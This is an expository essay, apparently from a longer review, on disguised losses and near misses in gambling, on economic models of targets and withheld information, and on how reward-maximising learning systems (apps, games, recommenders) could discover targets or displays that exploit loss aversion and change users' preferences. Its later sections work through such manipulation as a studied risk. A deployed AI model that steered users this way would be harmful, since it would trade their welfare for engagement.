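Many modern slot machines let a player bet on several lines at once. Barton and colleagues give the example of someone who bets 75 credits across 15 lines and gets 30 back. She has lost 45 credits, but the machine produces the lights and sounds of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

A disguised loss pays back part of the stake and can look like a gain, depending on the player's reference point. Here she stakes 75 and gets 30 back. Measured from her balance before the bet, the outcome is x = 30 − 75 = −45, and with λ = 2 its value is −90. If the celebration leads her to treat the stake as already gone, she measures from her balance after the bet, so x = +30 and the value is +30. A near miss, by contrast, pays nothing and makes a loss look close to a win.

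Betting on more lines makes these events more frequent. King-Parker and Sharman describe a simulation of 5,000 spins on the game Moneystorm. A bet on one line paid something on 15.4 percent of spins, and a bet on 20 lines did on 47.9 percent. The machine returned 90.5 percent of the money staked either way. But 20 lines cost 20 times as much per spin, so the player saw about three times as many apparent wins and lost 9,496 credits instead of 475.

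People miscount disguised losses as wins. In an Australian experiment, 940 people watched a video of ten spins, two of which were real wins. Those whose video also contained disguised losses estimated 3.02 wins on average, compared with 2.14 for the others. *What socio technical innovations can help prevent or reduce gambling harms*, a University of Bristol evidence review, describes this study and several others, including one in which students paused after disguised losses much as they did after wins. When the researchers replaced the happy sound with a negative one, the pauses became more like those after a loss. Because the payouts were the same, this is good evidence that the celebration itself matters. The pauses also distinguish disguised losses from near misses, which made Palmer and colleagues' players speed up.

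The evidence on persistence is again harder to interpret. Among 8,636 players of Norwegian gambling terminals, the odds of continuing were 26 percent lower after an ordinary loss than after a disguised one. But a disguised loss also returns some money, which the player can bet again. The amount returned seems to matter. In data on 42,669 American casino players, those who had three disguised losses in a row raised their next bet if each loss returned more than 75 percent of the stake, and lowered it if each returned less than 25 percent. In a laboratory experiment with 33 students, disguised losses influenced which game the students chose, but that choice was not significantly linked to how long they played.

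### When a learning system would show near misses

If software chooses which losing picture to display after the draw has produced a loss, every choice pays the player nothing. Near misses can therefore raise the system's reward more than other losing pictures only by changing what the player does next.

With the same machine and the same players, the system could learn three different policies depending on how its reward is defined. If the reward is the size of the next bet, Palmer and colleagues' results suggest that the system would learn to show two cherries more often. If it is the number of spins before the player leaves, the evidence gives little reason to expect this, and the system might not settle on any particular pattern. If it is minutes played, near misses could lower the reward, because people who spin faster may finish sooner.

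A system of this kind could also detect effects that the experiments missed, because an online casino can have far more players than even a large laboratory sample of 650 people. The system could also learn from each player's history, showing near misses to players who bet more after them and clear misses to players who leave after them. Near misses could then raise its reward even if their average effect across players was zero.

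## Why a payer who wants effort sets thresholds and controls information

Someone who pays for effort can often see only its results. A salesperson who closes no deals in a week may have been lazy or just unlucky. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here, the payer) wants work done, and the agent (the worker) has to put in the effort and can slack off unseen. The payer needs a rule for pay that makes effort worthwhile for the worker. Designers of a game or news feed who want people to stay have much the same problem, although they may reward people with points or information rather than money.

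Economists have worked out which rules a payer would choose if workers were perfectly rational. Their results are a useful baseline, because a target that would make sense even with such workers is poor evidence that anyone is exploiting a bias.

### Why a hard target can be cheap

Suppose a worker's output follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Its mean is 1 if he makes an effort and 0 if he doesn't. Effort costs him 1, his pay cannot fall below zero, and he cares only about his average gain. The payer offers a bonus B if his output reaches a bar. He will make the effort if

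B × [P(reaches the bar with effort) − P(reaches it without)] ≥ 1.

With the bar at 0.5, he reaches it 69 percent of the time if he works and 31 percent if he does not. The difference is 0.383, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.383, or 2.61. He collects it 69 percent of the time if he works, so the payer pays 1.81 on average. The table shows what happens as the bar rises.

| Bar | Chance of reaching it with effort | Chance without effort | Bonus needed | Expected pay |
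|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.61 | 1.81 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 4.14 | 1.28 |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 16.50 | 1.10 |

A higher bar needs a bigger bonus, but the payer hands it out so much less often that the total cost falls. This works because very good results are stronger evidence of effort. An output of 0.5 is equally likely whether or not the worker makes an effort, while an output of 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely if he does. An idle worker could expect to collect 0.81 by luck with the bar at 0.5, but only 0.28 with the bar at 1.5, and the payer has to leave a hard-working one at least that much better off.

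A piece rate of 1.46 for every unit of output above zero would also get him to work, at an expected cost of 1.58. That is more than the hard bar costs but less than the easy bar.

*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for normally distributed output, assuming that pay must lie between zero and some maximum. Any pay scheme within those limits can be replaced by one that pays the maximum for output above a bar and nothing below it. With the right bar, the replacement costs the same on average if the worker makes an effort, and gives him at least as much reason to do so. Without a maximum, the payer in the example would keep raising the bar, and a very few workers would win enormous prizes.

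Thresholds can also beat piece rates when the target is easy. In an example from *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025), output equals effort plus a random amount that is never negative. The payer offers a bonus of 1.5 for an output of at least 1. The worker chooses an effort of exactly 1, which guarantees the bonus, and the payer keeps 0.5 on average. The best contract that pays a fixed share of output gets an effort of only 0.73 and leaves the payer 0.46. The worker is equally well off under both contracts.

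A hard target alone therefore does not prove manipulation. The worker facing a bar of 1.5 works hard every time and still misses it 69 percent of the time. But he knows the odds, has no bias for the payer to exploit, and comes out 0.28 ahead on average.

A payer can tell people before a project starts that the target may get harder for some of them partway through. Cetemen and colleagues study a payer who can hold one review before the project ends and who announces in advance what each score will lead to. When the largest possible bonus is small, the best plan has up to four outcomes. The weakest performers leave with nothing, the next group continues with a demanding final target, and a better group continues with an easier one. The best may get the full bonus at once and stop working. The prospect of an easier final target gives people a reason to work hard in the first half when the bonus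 alone isn't enough.

### Two wages for a loss-averse worker

Loss aversion gives the payer a separate reason to use a threshold. *Binary Payment Schemes* (Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk, 2010) studies a loss-averse worker who judges his pay against what he expected, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. The cheapest contract for this worker has only two wages, even though the payer can measure performance finely and could set a different wage for every result. In standard theory, the payer should vary the wage with every result if the worker is only risk averse, meaning that he values each extra dollar less than the last.

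Their earlier working paper, *The Optimality of Simple Contracts* (2008), gives the example of a job that pays $5,000 for good performance, $4,400 for mediocre and $4,000 for bad. A worker who performs badly feels a loss of $400 compared with a mediocre result and $1,000 compared with a good one, each weighted by how likely he thought that result was. If his performance is mediocre, he feels both a loss of $600 compared with a good result and a gain of $400 compared with a bad one.

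Each pair of wages enters his expectations twice. He might get the lower wage and miss the higher one, which is a loss weighted by λ, or the reverse, which is an equally likely gain weighted by 1. The net cost of each pair is therefore

(λ − 1) × (gap between the wages) × (probability of one) × (probability of the other).

If the three results are equally likely and λ = 2, the pairs add up to (600 + 400 + 1,000)/9, or about $222. The worker foresees this disappointment and will not take the job unless the pay makes up for it. The payer therefore wants to provide enough incentive with as little expected disappointment as possible.

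The wages in the example rise in two steps, $400 from bad to mediocre and $600 from mediocre to good. Within a given step, each added dollar causes as much disappointment and adds as much incentive as the last. The payer should therefore put the whole raise on the step that adds the most incentive for the disappointment it causes, which leaves only two different wages.

In another of their examples, performance at the effort the payer wants is excellent 30 percent of the time, satisfactory 35 percent and inadequate 35 percent. If λ is 1.5, a dollar paid for satisfactory work or better costs 11.4 cents in disappointment and adds 57.5 cents of incentive, so a dollar's worth of incentive costs 20 cents. A dollar paid only for excellent work costs 10.5 cents in disappointment and adds 32 cents of incentive, so a dollar's worth of incentive costs 33 cents. The payer therefore sets the threshold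 at satisfactory and pays nothing extra for excellence.

The exact result applies to a worker who is loss averse but not risk averse. It still holds if the worker is slightly risk averse, and in all the paper's numerical examples with λ at 1.3 or above, the best contract still used only two wages for three grades of performance.

The proof also assumes that λ is at most 2, which is stricter than it sounds. The model adds gains and losses to the ordinary value of money, so against a fixed reference point, losing a dollar lowers utility by 1 + λ and gaining one raises it by 2. If losses weigh twice as much as gains overall, as the average estimate suggests, λ is 3. At that level the theory makes some strange predictions. A worker would refuse a free ticket with a 40 percent chance of winning $100, because he would be too afraid of not winning. He may also respond to incentives only by working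 as hard as he can or not at all, so the payer can't get him to work at a level in between. The payer can fix this by sometimes overlooking a bad result.

The payer's total cost always rises with this worker's loss aversion, λ, because the worker demands compensation for the disappointment he expects. If he is more likely than not to get the bonus, greater loss aversion does mean that a smaller bonus will do, because he works partly to avoid missing it, but the total cost still rises. The payer can profit from the worker's disappointment only if the worker fails to foresee it when he agrees to the deal. That may be quite common in apps, where people join for free and encounter the targets later.

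Goals with no money attached are a simpler case. Young's *A theory of systematic goal deviation* models a planner who sets goals for a loss-averse "doer" and disagrees with the doer about how much effort to make. If they disagree only a little, the planner does best by setting a goal the doer will achieve. If they disagree a lot, the planner does best by setting one the doer will miss, because the doer still works harder to reduce the shortfall. People who keep missing goals may therefore have a goal-setter whose interests differ widely from theirs. But in the earlier example with the bar at 1.5, the worker also missed most of the time, only because a hard bar cost the payer less.

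### When a straight line is better

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives a classic explanation of why anyone pays by the piece when thresholds are so useful. In its model, the worker can keep adjusting his effort as results come in. Under the paper's assumptions about risk and randomness, the best contract is linear, paying a fixed amount plus a constant rate for each unit of output.

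Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this partly to the worker's ability to exploit complicated schemes. Suppose a driver gets $100 for 100 rides in a week. If she has done 100 by Friday, she has no further reason to drive, and if she has done only 40, she may as well give up. A payment of $1 a ride motivates her equally in both cases. Salespeople can also meet annual quotas by moving sales from one year to another or cutting prices, at their employer's expense. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a good rule has to work well in many different circumstances, which a complicated one is unlikely to do.

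The case for thresholds is therefore strongest when workers do not know how they are doing. Cetemen and colleagues assume that nobody, including the worker, sees any output before the review. So a payer who uses a threshold has a reason to control what workers learn about their progress. Because of the goal gradient, the payer might want to show how many rides remain to a driver who has completed 95 and hide it from one who has completed 40.

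A company may also keep its bonus formula secret for the more innocent purpose of stopping people from gaming it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) considers a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. If he knows how the payer will reward each task, he concentrates on the easier one. If he is unsure which will earn more, he has a reason to do both, although he dislikes the uncertainty and the payer may have to compensate him for it.

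### Moving the goalposts

In *Moving the Goalposts*, Ely and Szydlowski (2020) model a payer who knows how far away the target is and a worker who does not. They ask what the payer should disclose, and when, to get the most work done. The best policy first makes the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, the payer tells him only once he has done enough that the task is worth finishing.

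Suppose a worker gains 10 from finishing a task and loses 1 for each day he works on it. The task is either easy, taking 6 days, with probability 0.4, or hard, taking 14 days, with probability 0.6. Finishing it therefore leaves him 4 better off if it is easy and 4 worse off if it is hard.

If the payer tells the truth at the start, the worker does the easy tasks and refuses the hard ones, so he works an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 days. If the payer never says anything, the worker does no work, because he would lose 0.8 on average by working.

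The payer can do much better by warning the worker about some of the hard tasks. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks are easy and 60 are hard. The payer reveals at the start that 20 of the hard ones are hard, and the worker turns these down. The payer stays silent about the other 80. The worker knows this rule, so he knows that a task with no warning is equally likely to be easy or hard. He gains 4 if it is easy and loses 4 if it is hard, so he expects to break even and is just willing to start. Averaged over all 100 tasks, he works (40 × 6 + 40 × 14)/100 = 8 days per task.

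If the task is not finished on day 6, he learns that it is hard. He cannot recover the 6 he has already spent, but eight more days will cost him 8 and bring him 10, so he gains 2 by continuing, and he finishes. He ends up 4 worse off than if he had never started, and he would have refused the task had he known it was hard. Each decision was right given what he knew at the time, so he did not commit the sunk-cost fallacy of continuing merely because he had already put so much in.

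The payer only has to wait until day 4, not day 6, because by then only ten days of work remain and the worker is already willing to finish. On day 3, eleven days would remain, and he would quit.

No other way of releasing the information gets more than 8 days. A rational worker loses 4 on each hard task and gains 4 on each easy one, so he will accept hard tasks only if he gets at least as many easy ones. Only 40 tasks in 100 are easy, so he will finish at most 40 hard ones.

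| What the payer does | Expected days of work | Worker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth at the start | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Says nothing about any task | 0 | 0 |
| Admits "hard" in a third of hard cases | 8 | 0 |
| Says nothing, and the worker takes silence to mean "easy" | 10.8 | −0.8 |

The last row shows the results for a naive worker. The payer never has to tell him that a task is hard, gets 10.8 days of work, and leaves him worse off on average than if he had stayed at home. A worker who understands the rule cannot end up below zero on average, although he still misses out on the 1.6 he would have gained from full disclosure. Because the definition of a manipulative target requires a bias, the naive worker's case meets it more easily than the rational worker's.

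The rational worker's case also requires the payer to keep a promise. Whenever a task is hard, the payer would prefer to stay silent and get 14 days of work instead of none. If the worker expects the payer to do so, silence no longer encourages him and he does not start. The policy needs a contract, a reputation or perhaps software that the payer cannot change from case to case.

Such a policy can keep only a limited share of rational people working. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) studies a version with two rounds of work. Each round costs c, and finishing is worth R, which is more than one round costs but less than two. The paper shows that at most a share (R − c)/c of workers can put in both rounds, whatever they believed at the start or learned along the way. If finishing is worth 15 and each round costs 10, the limit is 50 percent. A higher share would mean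 that some workers were making mistakes or that the observer was wrong about the costs and rewards. The limit also assumes that workers get their information independently. If one misleading announcement reaches everybody, they could all reasonably put in both rounds.

A payer can also hide the size of the reward instead of the distance to it. In *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021), the head of a laboratory knows better than a junior researcher how much a project would help the researcher's career. Both can see when the project is finished. If valuable and worthless projects are equally likely to succeed, delaying the news of a project's value helps the head only if she is less patient than the researcher. But if valuable projects tend to finish sooner, each week without success makes the researcher more pessimistic, and some delay always helps. A simple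 way to improve on telling him everything at the start is to give him a reason for optimism, wait until he is about to quit, and then tell him what the project is worth, so that he stays if it is valuable.

### Keeping people waiting for an answer

A news feed or video site may care only about how long a user stays, while the user may be there to find something out. Hébert and Zhong (2022) analyse this case in *Engagement Maximization*. In their model, the platform knows exactly what the user wants and chooses what she sees. She can take in only so much information at a time and can leave whenever she likes. They prove that the platform's best strategy leaves a rational user no better off than if she had made her decision with no information.

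In one example, a user has to choose between two options that look equally good. She gains 1 from a correct choice, loses 1 from a wrong one, and loses 2 per unit of time she waits. The platform can either show useful items often but make them less informative, or show them rarely and make them more informative.

If she could design the feed herself, she would choose items that point to the right answer 73 percent of the time, and her expected gain would be 0.24 after allowing for the wait. The platform could instead show rarer items that are right 92 percent of the time. She would still stay, because her expected gain would still be positive, at 0.02, but she would wait more than three and a half times as long on average. With even rarer and more accurate items, the platform can reduce her expected gain to zero.

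Users in this model end up well informed because the items that lead them to a decision are unusually accurate, but the time they spend waiting cancels out the benefit. They are no worse off than if they had never opened the app, and 0.24 worse off than they would be with a feed they had designed themselves.

The result depends on how much the platform can control. When Hébert and Zhong limit the kinds of items it can show, the user can keep some of the benefit. If items can change her mind only gradually, then under some conditions her interests and the platform's coincide and she keeps all of it. Real platforms also don't know each user's preferences perfectly, so zero benefit is best understood as the limit a platform would approach with unlimited data and control.

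In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) allow the platform to value extra time in different ways. The platform's best policy divides time into blocks, like advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The user learns nothing during a block. At the end she may get the full answer, and if she does not, she is only just willing to sit through another block.

For example, suppose an answer adds 10 to a user's utility and each advertisement subtracts 1. The platform could give her the answer after exactly ten advertisements, or it could give her a 10 percent chance of getting it after each one. Either way, she watches ten advertisements on average and her expected gain is zero. The fixed schedule makes her more eager to stay as she approaches the tenth advertisement. Under the random one, watching another is always just barely worthwhile, even after thirty. The fixed schedule is better for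 the platform if each additional minute of her time is worth less to it than the last, and the random one is better if each is worth more.

Unlike the payer with the hard tasks, this platform does not need to commit in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it can always adjust its policy so that it will want to keep its word later, by giving the user some real information as she goes. She keeps that information, so she could leave and make a fairly good decision, and the platform has to keep providing what it promised if it wants her to stay.

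All of this assumes that the platform and the user start with the same beliefs. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, study what happens when they disagree. Suppose an investor is surer than the platform that a share will rise. She highly values a promise to tell her as soon as there is proof. Giving her proof would end her visit, but the platform does not expect to find any, so it gives up little by making the promise. The platform therefore often does best by first offering confirmation of what the user already believes, which the paper calls catering to the bias. It can also keep people longer by tailoring the information to each user than by showing everyone the same thing.

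### Hiding success from the worker

A payer can also get more work by not telling people that they have already succeeded. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025) studies a worker who can pause in secret and a payer who alone can see whether he has succeeded. The payer wants to maximize effort minus the rewards it pays. The best contract begins with a silent phase, in which the worker gets no feedback and keeps going even if he has already succeeded. After that the payer tells him everything, and he stops as soon as he has succeeded.

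A payer who withholds news of success gets more work but has to offer a larger reward. Suppose a day of work costs the worker 0.5 and brings success at a rate of 10 percent a day, with a deadline of ten days. If the payer reports success immediately, a reward of 5 is enough to keep him working, and he works 6.3 days on average. If the payer says nothing until the end, he works all ten days, but the reward has to be 13.6 to make up for the chance that he has already succeeded and is working for nothing. The expected payment rises from 3.2 to 8.6, and that increase is far more than the extra days are worth to the payer.

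The payer should therefore withhold information only briefly and early in the contract. Ely and colleagues show that hiding it late requires larger later rewards. Those would tempt the worker to rest now and work later, so the payer would have to raise the earlier rewards too. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why some professional firms tell junior staff little about their performance in the early years.

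In this model, the payer has to compensate a rational worker for withholding information. This matters less to a company that rewards users with badges or in-game items that they value. A company can also give less compensation if users don't realize that it may be hiding their success.

### Targets that rise when people work faster

Many employers base next month's target on this month's output, so a worker who speeds up makes her own future target harder. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a warehouse pays an hourly bonus of $2 times a worker's output divided by her target. If her target is 100 items an hour and she meets it, her bonus is $2. If she speeds up to 110, she gets $2.20 until the firm raises her target to 110. After that, she has to keep up the faster pace just to get $2, and if she goes back to 100 items, she gets $1.82.

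A worker who understands this should hold back. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (2023), Abeler, Huffman and Raymond tested whether real workers do. They persuaded a company to introduce such a ratchet for randomly chosen new recruits at a large warehouse, in an experiment with 1,294 people. They estimated that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent. The actual reduction was 0.1 percent, which was not statistically significant. Pay did matter to these workers, since output had risen by 12.5 percent when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly wages.

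Workers were hardly better at recognizing the ratchet when they had longer to learn. A second experiment, with 1,447 workers, lasted ten months and gave them more opportunity to learn from one another, but they slowed down by only 1.0 percent.

The warehouse workers could have had good reasons not to slow down, such as fear of losing their jobs. The researchers gave workers from the same warehouse an online task where nobody could fire them. In one version the incentives were as complicated as in the warehouse, and people again barely responded. In a simpler version, their effort came very close to the model's prediction for a rational worker. When asked to describe the best strategy, 44 percent of people in the simple version mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 19 percent in the complicated one. Those who noticed this effect online had also responded more in the warehouse. This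 is strong evidence that most of the others had not noticed the ratchet.

Further online experiments identified three features that hid the ratchet. The firm explained the scheme in target rates, so workers had to calculate the money themselves. The effect of today's speed on tomorrow's pay was hard to think through, and random variation in the targets distracted workers. Each feature moved people closer to behaving as if the ratchet did not exist. People who did worse on a short test of whether they look past the obvious answer were more likely to miss the ratchet.

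These experiments are direct evidence that a moving target can keep effort high even without loss aversion, because people do not notice how it moves. Managers and researchers designed the scheme, so the experiments are not evidence that an algorithm would find it.

It is less clear that the ratchet harmed the workers. Under the scheme they faced, Abeler and colleagues estimate that working too hard made them significantly worse off. But if everyone had understood the ratchet, the workers would have slowed down and the firm would have changed the contract. The researchers calculate that, compared with that outcome, the hidden ratchet raised the firm's profits and, under some assumptions, left the workers better off too.

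## How a learning system arrives at a manipulative target

The warehouse ratchet's designers understood how it worked, but a learning system can arrive at an equally effective target by trial and error alone.

### What the system records, changes and counts

Consider an app that sets weekly targets for language lessons. Before each decision, it has data on how many lessons the user has left, how often she has practised, and what she did after missing earlier targets. It can change the target, the odds of a bonus, the timing of a reminder or the look of the progress bar. Its reward is the number of lessons she completes.

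*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with similar parts and a benevolent purpose. A simulated patient moves step by step towards a healed shoulder. The software observes which step she is on and whether she did her exercises last time. It can make exercising feel less of a burden, for instance with a badge, get her to care more about the future, or do nothing. It gains reward when she reaches the goal, and loses reward when she gives up and each time it intervenes.

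The best plan depends on how far the patient is from the goal, because short-sighted patients find the goal more attractive the closer they get to it. One simulated patient is very short-sighted and finds the exercises very unpleasant, and the software should help her only at the last step before the goal. Another is just as short-sighted but minds the exercises less, and she needs help at every step except the last.

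The same software could have a different best plan if its reward changed. Treatment ends when the patient reaches the goal, so a system rewarded for every session would earn more reward by keeping the patient short of it.

Nofshin and colleagues give their software a model of how patients decide, but many learners do without one. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. It corrects the estimate after every trial:

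Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. As before, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how quickly the estimates change. Suppose the app's estimate for a target of 17 lessons is 10, and a user then completes 17. If α is 0.1 and later weeks don't count, the estimate rises to 10.7. With enough users and a small α, it gets close to the average number of lessons users complete under that target. The app mostly offers the target with the highest estimate and occasionally tries others. The formula has no term for loss aversion or for whether the user is better off.

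### A target of 17

A small model shows where this leads. A user gains 15 from taking part, and effort e costs her e²/20. She treats the target g as a reference point, as in Heath, Larrick and Wu's account of goals. Each unit of effort above the target adds 1 to her welfare, and each unit by which she falls short subtracts 2:

U = 15 − e²/20 + (e − g) if e ≥ g

U = 15 − e²/20 + 2(e − g) if e < g

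If she doesn't take part, she gets 0.

At effort e, one more unit of effort lowers her payoff by about e/10. Above the target, that unit is worth 1, so she stops at an effort of 10. Below the target, it is worth 2, so she would go up to 20. If the target is between 10 and 20, she therefore stops when she reaches it.

| Target | Effort | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
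| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 17 | 17 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0 (she declines) | 0 |

A learner rewarded only for the user's effort picks a target of 17. The highest target the user would accept is √300, or about 17.3. At 20, she would end up with 15 − 20 = −5, so she stays away.

The app can learn this from six averages, one for each target. Suppose effort also varies at random between people, with a standard deviation of 5. If the app tries each target on 100 users, the averages for 15 and 17 will typically be nearly three standard errors apart, so 600 users are enough. The app never records welfare, the last column of the table. If welfare were its reward, the same procedure would pick a target of 0.

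A user with a target of 17 does exactly 17, so she never feels the loss she is working to avoid. In the app's records, 17 would look like a well-chosen target that everyone meets.

Whether 17 is a manipulative target depends partly on facts the table doesn't show. The app settled on 17 because that target raises the user's effort through loss aversion. A target of 10 would serve her better, leaving her with 10 instead of 0.55, though even with 17 she is slightly better off than if she had never used the app. The target is covert if the app presents 17 as the right amount for her, and much less covert if she knows the app chose it to get the most work out of her.

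We can check whether loss aversion is responsible by setting the slope to 1 on both sides of the target. The user then makes an effort of 10 whatever the target is, as long as she takes part. A target of 17 earns the learner no more reward than a target of 0, although the learner might still settle on 17 by chance.

The user in the table is protected because she can decline. A payer who rewards loss-averse contestants can face the same limit. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) finds that when loss aversion is strong, the payer has to consider whether people will enter at all, and the best set of prizes includes one for last place.

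But suppose the user adopts the target before she decides whether to stay, so that quitting counts as falling short by the whole target. With a target of 20, quitting gives her −40 and staying gives her −5, so she stays and does 20. Higher targets don't increase her effort, so a learner rewarded for effort has no reason to prefer 20 to 30, even though her welfare falls to −25 at 30. A free app that shows people a target as soon as they join may be closer to this version than to the table.

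People who set goals for others can arrive at similar targets. *Goal Setting and Monetary Incentives* (Gómez-Miñambres, Corgnet and Hernán-Gonzalez, 2013) reports an experiment in which workers added up tables of 36 numbers and could browse the internet whenever they liked. Managers kept half of the earnings and could set a goal that had no effect on pay. They chose goals that were challenging but within reach of an average worker. Less able workers produced 40 percent more than similar workers without goals, while the most able produced the same amount with or without them. A possible reason, based on the paper's model, is that a goal below what someone would do anyway changes nothing. Expectations can also serve as targets. *The psychology of prizes* (2024) cites a 2011 experiment in which people worked longer when researchers changed what they expected to earn.

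Data on each user's history makes the learner more effective. Suppose half the users gain 15 from taking part and half gain 8. The first group will accept a target of 17, while the second will accept 12 but not 13. If everyone must have the same target, the learner does best with 12, because 17 drives away the second group and brings an average effort of only 8.5. If past behaviour reveals which group a user belongs to, the learner can set 17 for the first group and 12 for the second. This raises average effort from 12 to 14.5, with the whole increase coming from the people who enjoy the app most.

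### When near misses bring more reward than wins

Suppose a learning system decides whether each round of a free mobile game ends in a win, a near miss or a clear loss, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the player comes back for another round. If players return 60 percent of the time after a win, 70 percent after a near miss and 50 percent after a clear loss, the system will come to favour near misses. If those rates stay the same, players who always get near misses will play an average of 1/(1 − 0.70), or about 3.3, rounds, compared with 2.5 for players who always win.

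Now lower the return rate after a near miss to 50 percent. The same code, with the same reward, favours wins.

These rates are invented, and the gambling experiments give little reason to expect 70 percent. But a company cannot tell from the code alone whether its software will learn to produce near misses, because that depends on how its players react.

### Conditions for finding a bias

In both examples, the learner finds the bias only if it controls something that triggers the bias, it tries enough alternatives, its reward depends on the behaviour that the bias affects, and the bias is stable.

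In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) pair simulated loss-averse humans with reward-maximizing learners in simple two-player games. The humans have a λ of 2.25 and overweight small probabilities. The results range from behaviour barely distinguishable from that of ordinary players to anomalies that prospect theory predicts. But the learner can only make the moves the game allows and cannot announce a target or choose how to display a score, so the simulations provide little evidence of what it would do with those powers.

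Too little exploration can hide the effect completely. An app that tried only targets of 0, 5 and 10 would record an effort of 10 every time, so targets would appear to make no difference. If it started at 0 and raised the target one lesson at a time, effort would not improve until the target reached 11. Small effects also take more data to detect, and the app would need 100 times as many users per target to detect a difference of 0.2 lessons as reliably as a difference of 2.

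A bias may also wear off. The goals in Gómez-Miñambres and colleagues' experiment became less effective over time. Suppose 70 percent of players return after a first near miss, and the rate drops by 8 points with each further one, to 62 and then 54, while the rate after a win stays at 60. A learner that counts each player's near misses and maximizes only the chance of the next return would show two near misses and then a win. Without that count, it could estimate only an average rate, which would depend on how often it had already used near misses.

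Users may also react to the system itself. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a platform keeps showing articles in favour of a policy to a simulated user who opposes it, and her opinion drifts. If she gradually cuts down her use, her opinion moves back to where it started. A learner whose users react this way loses engagement when it pushes them, much as the app loses the user at a target of 20. This protects users only if they notice the drift and care about it.

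The remaining condition is that the reward depends on later behaviour. If the software were rewarded for how much players enjoyed the round they had just finished, it would probably let them win. It learns to produce near misses only because it is rewarded when players return. A designer might therefore hope to prevent manipulation by having the learner count only immediate reward.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives, for example by changing what its users like. In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause such a shift is present if doing so would raise performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would tend to acquire the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is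 pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but a learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

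The researchers then added an outer loop that trained a population of learners, regularly compared them, and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each one still learned only from immediate reward, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round were receiving their extra point during the comparison, so the outer loop tended to copy them.

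Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any outer loop. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, most of its experience came from cooperating after cooperating, which paid 0, and defecting after defecting, which paid −0.5. It could then credit the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. This happened in 10 of 30 runs, but only with a specially chosen starting point.

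Companies could easily create an outer loop by accident. Suppose a team trains its app's software only on today's lessons, but every month managers keep the version with the most active users. The monthly choice rewards versions that shape users' later behaviour, even though the training does not.

### Recommenders that change their users

The argument that feeds could learn to manipulate people predates these simulations. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) describe a social network's feed as a reinforcement learner. The learner's state includes a rough estimate of the user's state of mind, its actions are the posts it shows, and its reward is profit or a stand-in such as time on the site. They suggest that it could discover habits that casinos already exploit, such as people's strong response to rewards that come unpredictably.

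They ran no simulations, and their examples support the argument only indirectly. In one, a program learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner, which exploited a weakness in the game. In another, a group of companies found during the 2016 US election that fake political stories brought the most clicks, so they produced more of them. The second example shows that chasing clicks can lead to harmful content, but people did the trial and error rather than a learning system.

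Albanie and colleagues worry most about deep neural networks, whose strategies can be too complicated for people to understand, but they say a fairly simple algorithm could have found the fake-news strategy. The language app supports this, because it needed only a list of six averages to find 17. Complicated networks could matter more when the system has to work out which users are susceptible.

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article, to see whether their test results held there. Showing an article to a user made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender predicted what users would click on. Its accuracy could improve through better predictions or through changing its users until they were easier to predict.

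With an outer loop that selected for accuracy, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. All the recommenders had an incentive to cause these changes, but only fairly capable ones exploited it. The outer loop increased the changes among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent and reduced them among those below that.

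Krueger and colleagues point out that they built the effect of articles on users into the site, so some change was bound to happen. Their evidence concerns how much the training method adds to that change. The pattern appeared only under settings that let the mix of users change faster than users' interests.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) object that these learners were unlike the deep reinforcement learning that large platforms had begun to use. They also offer a testable definition of user tampering, which compares the policy a recommender learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the recommender is exploiting user tampering. Setting both slopes to 1 in the language app model makes the same kind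 of comparison.

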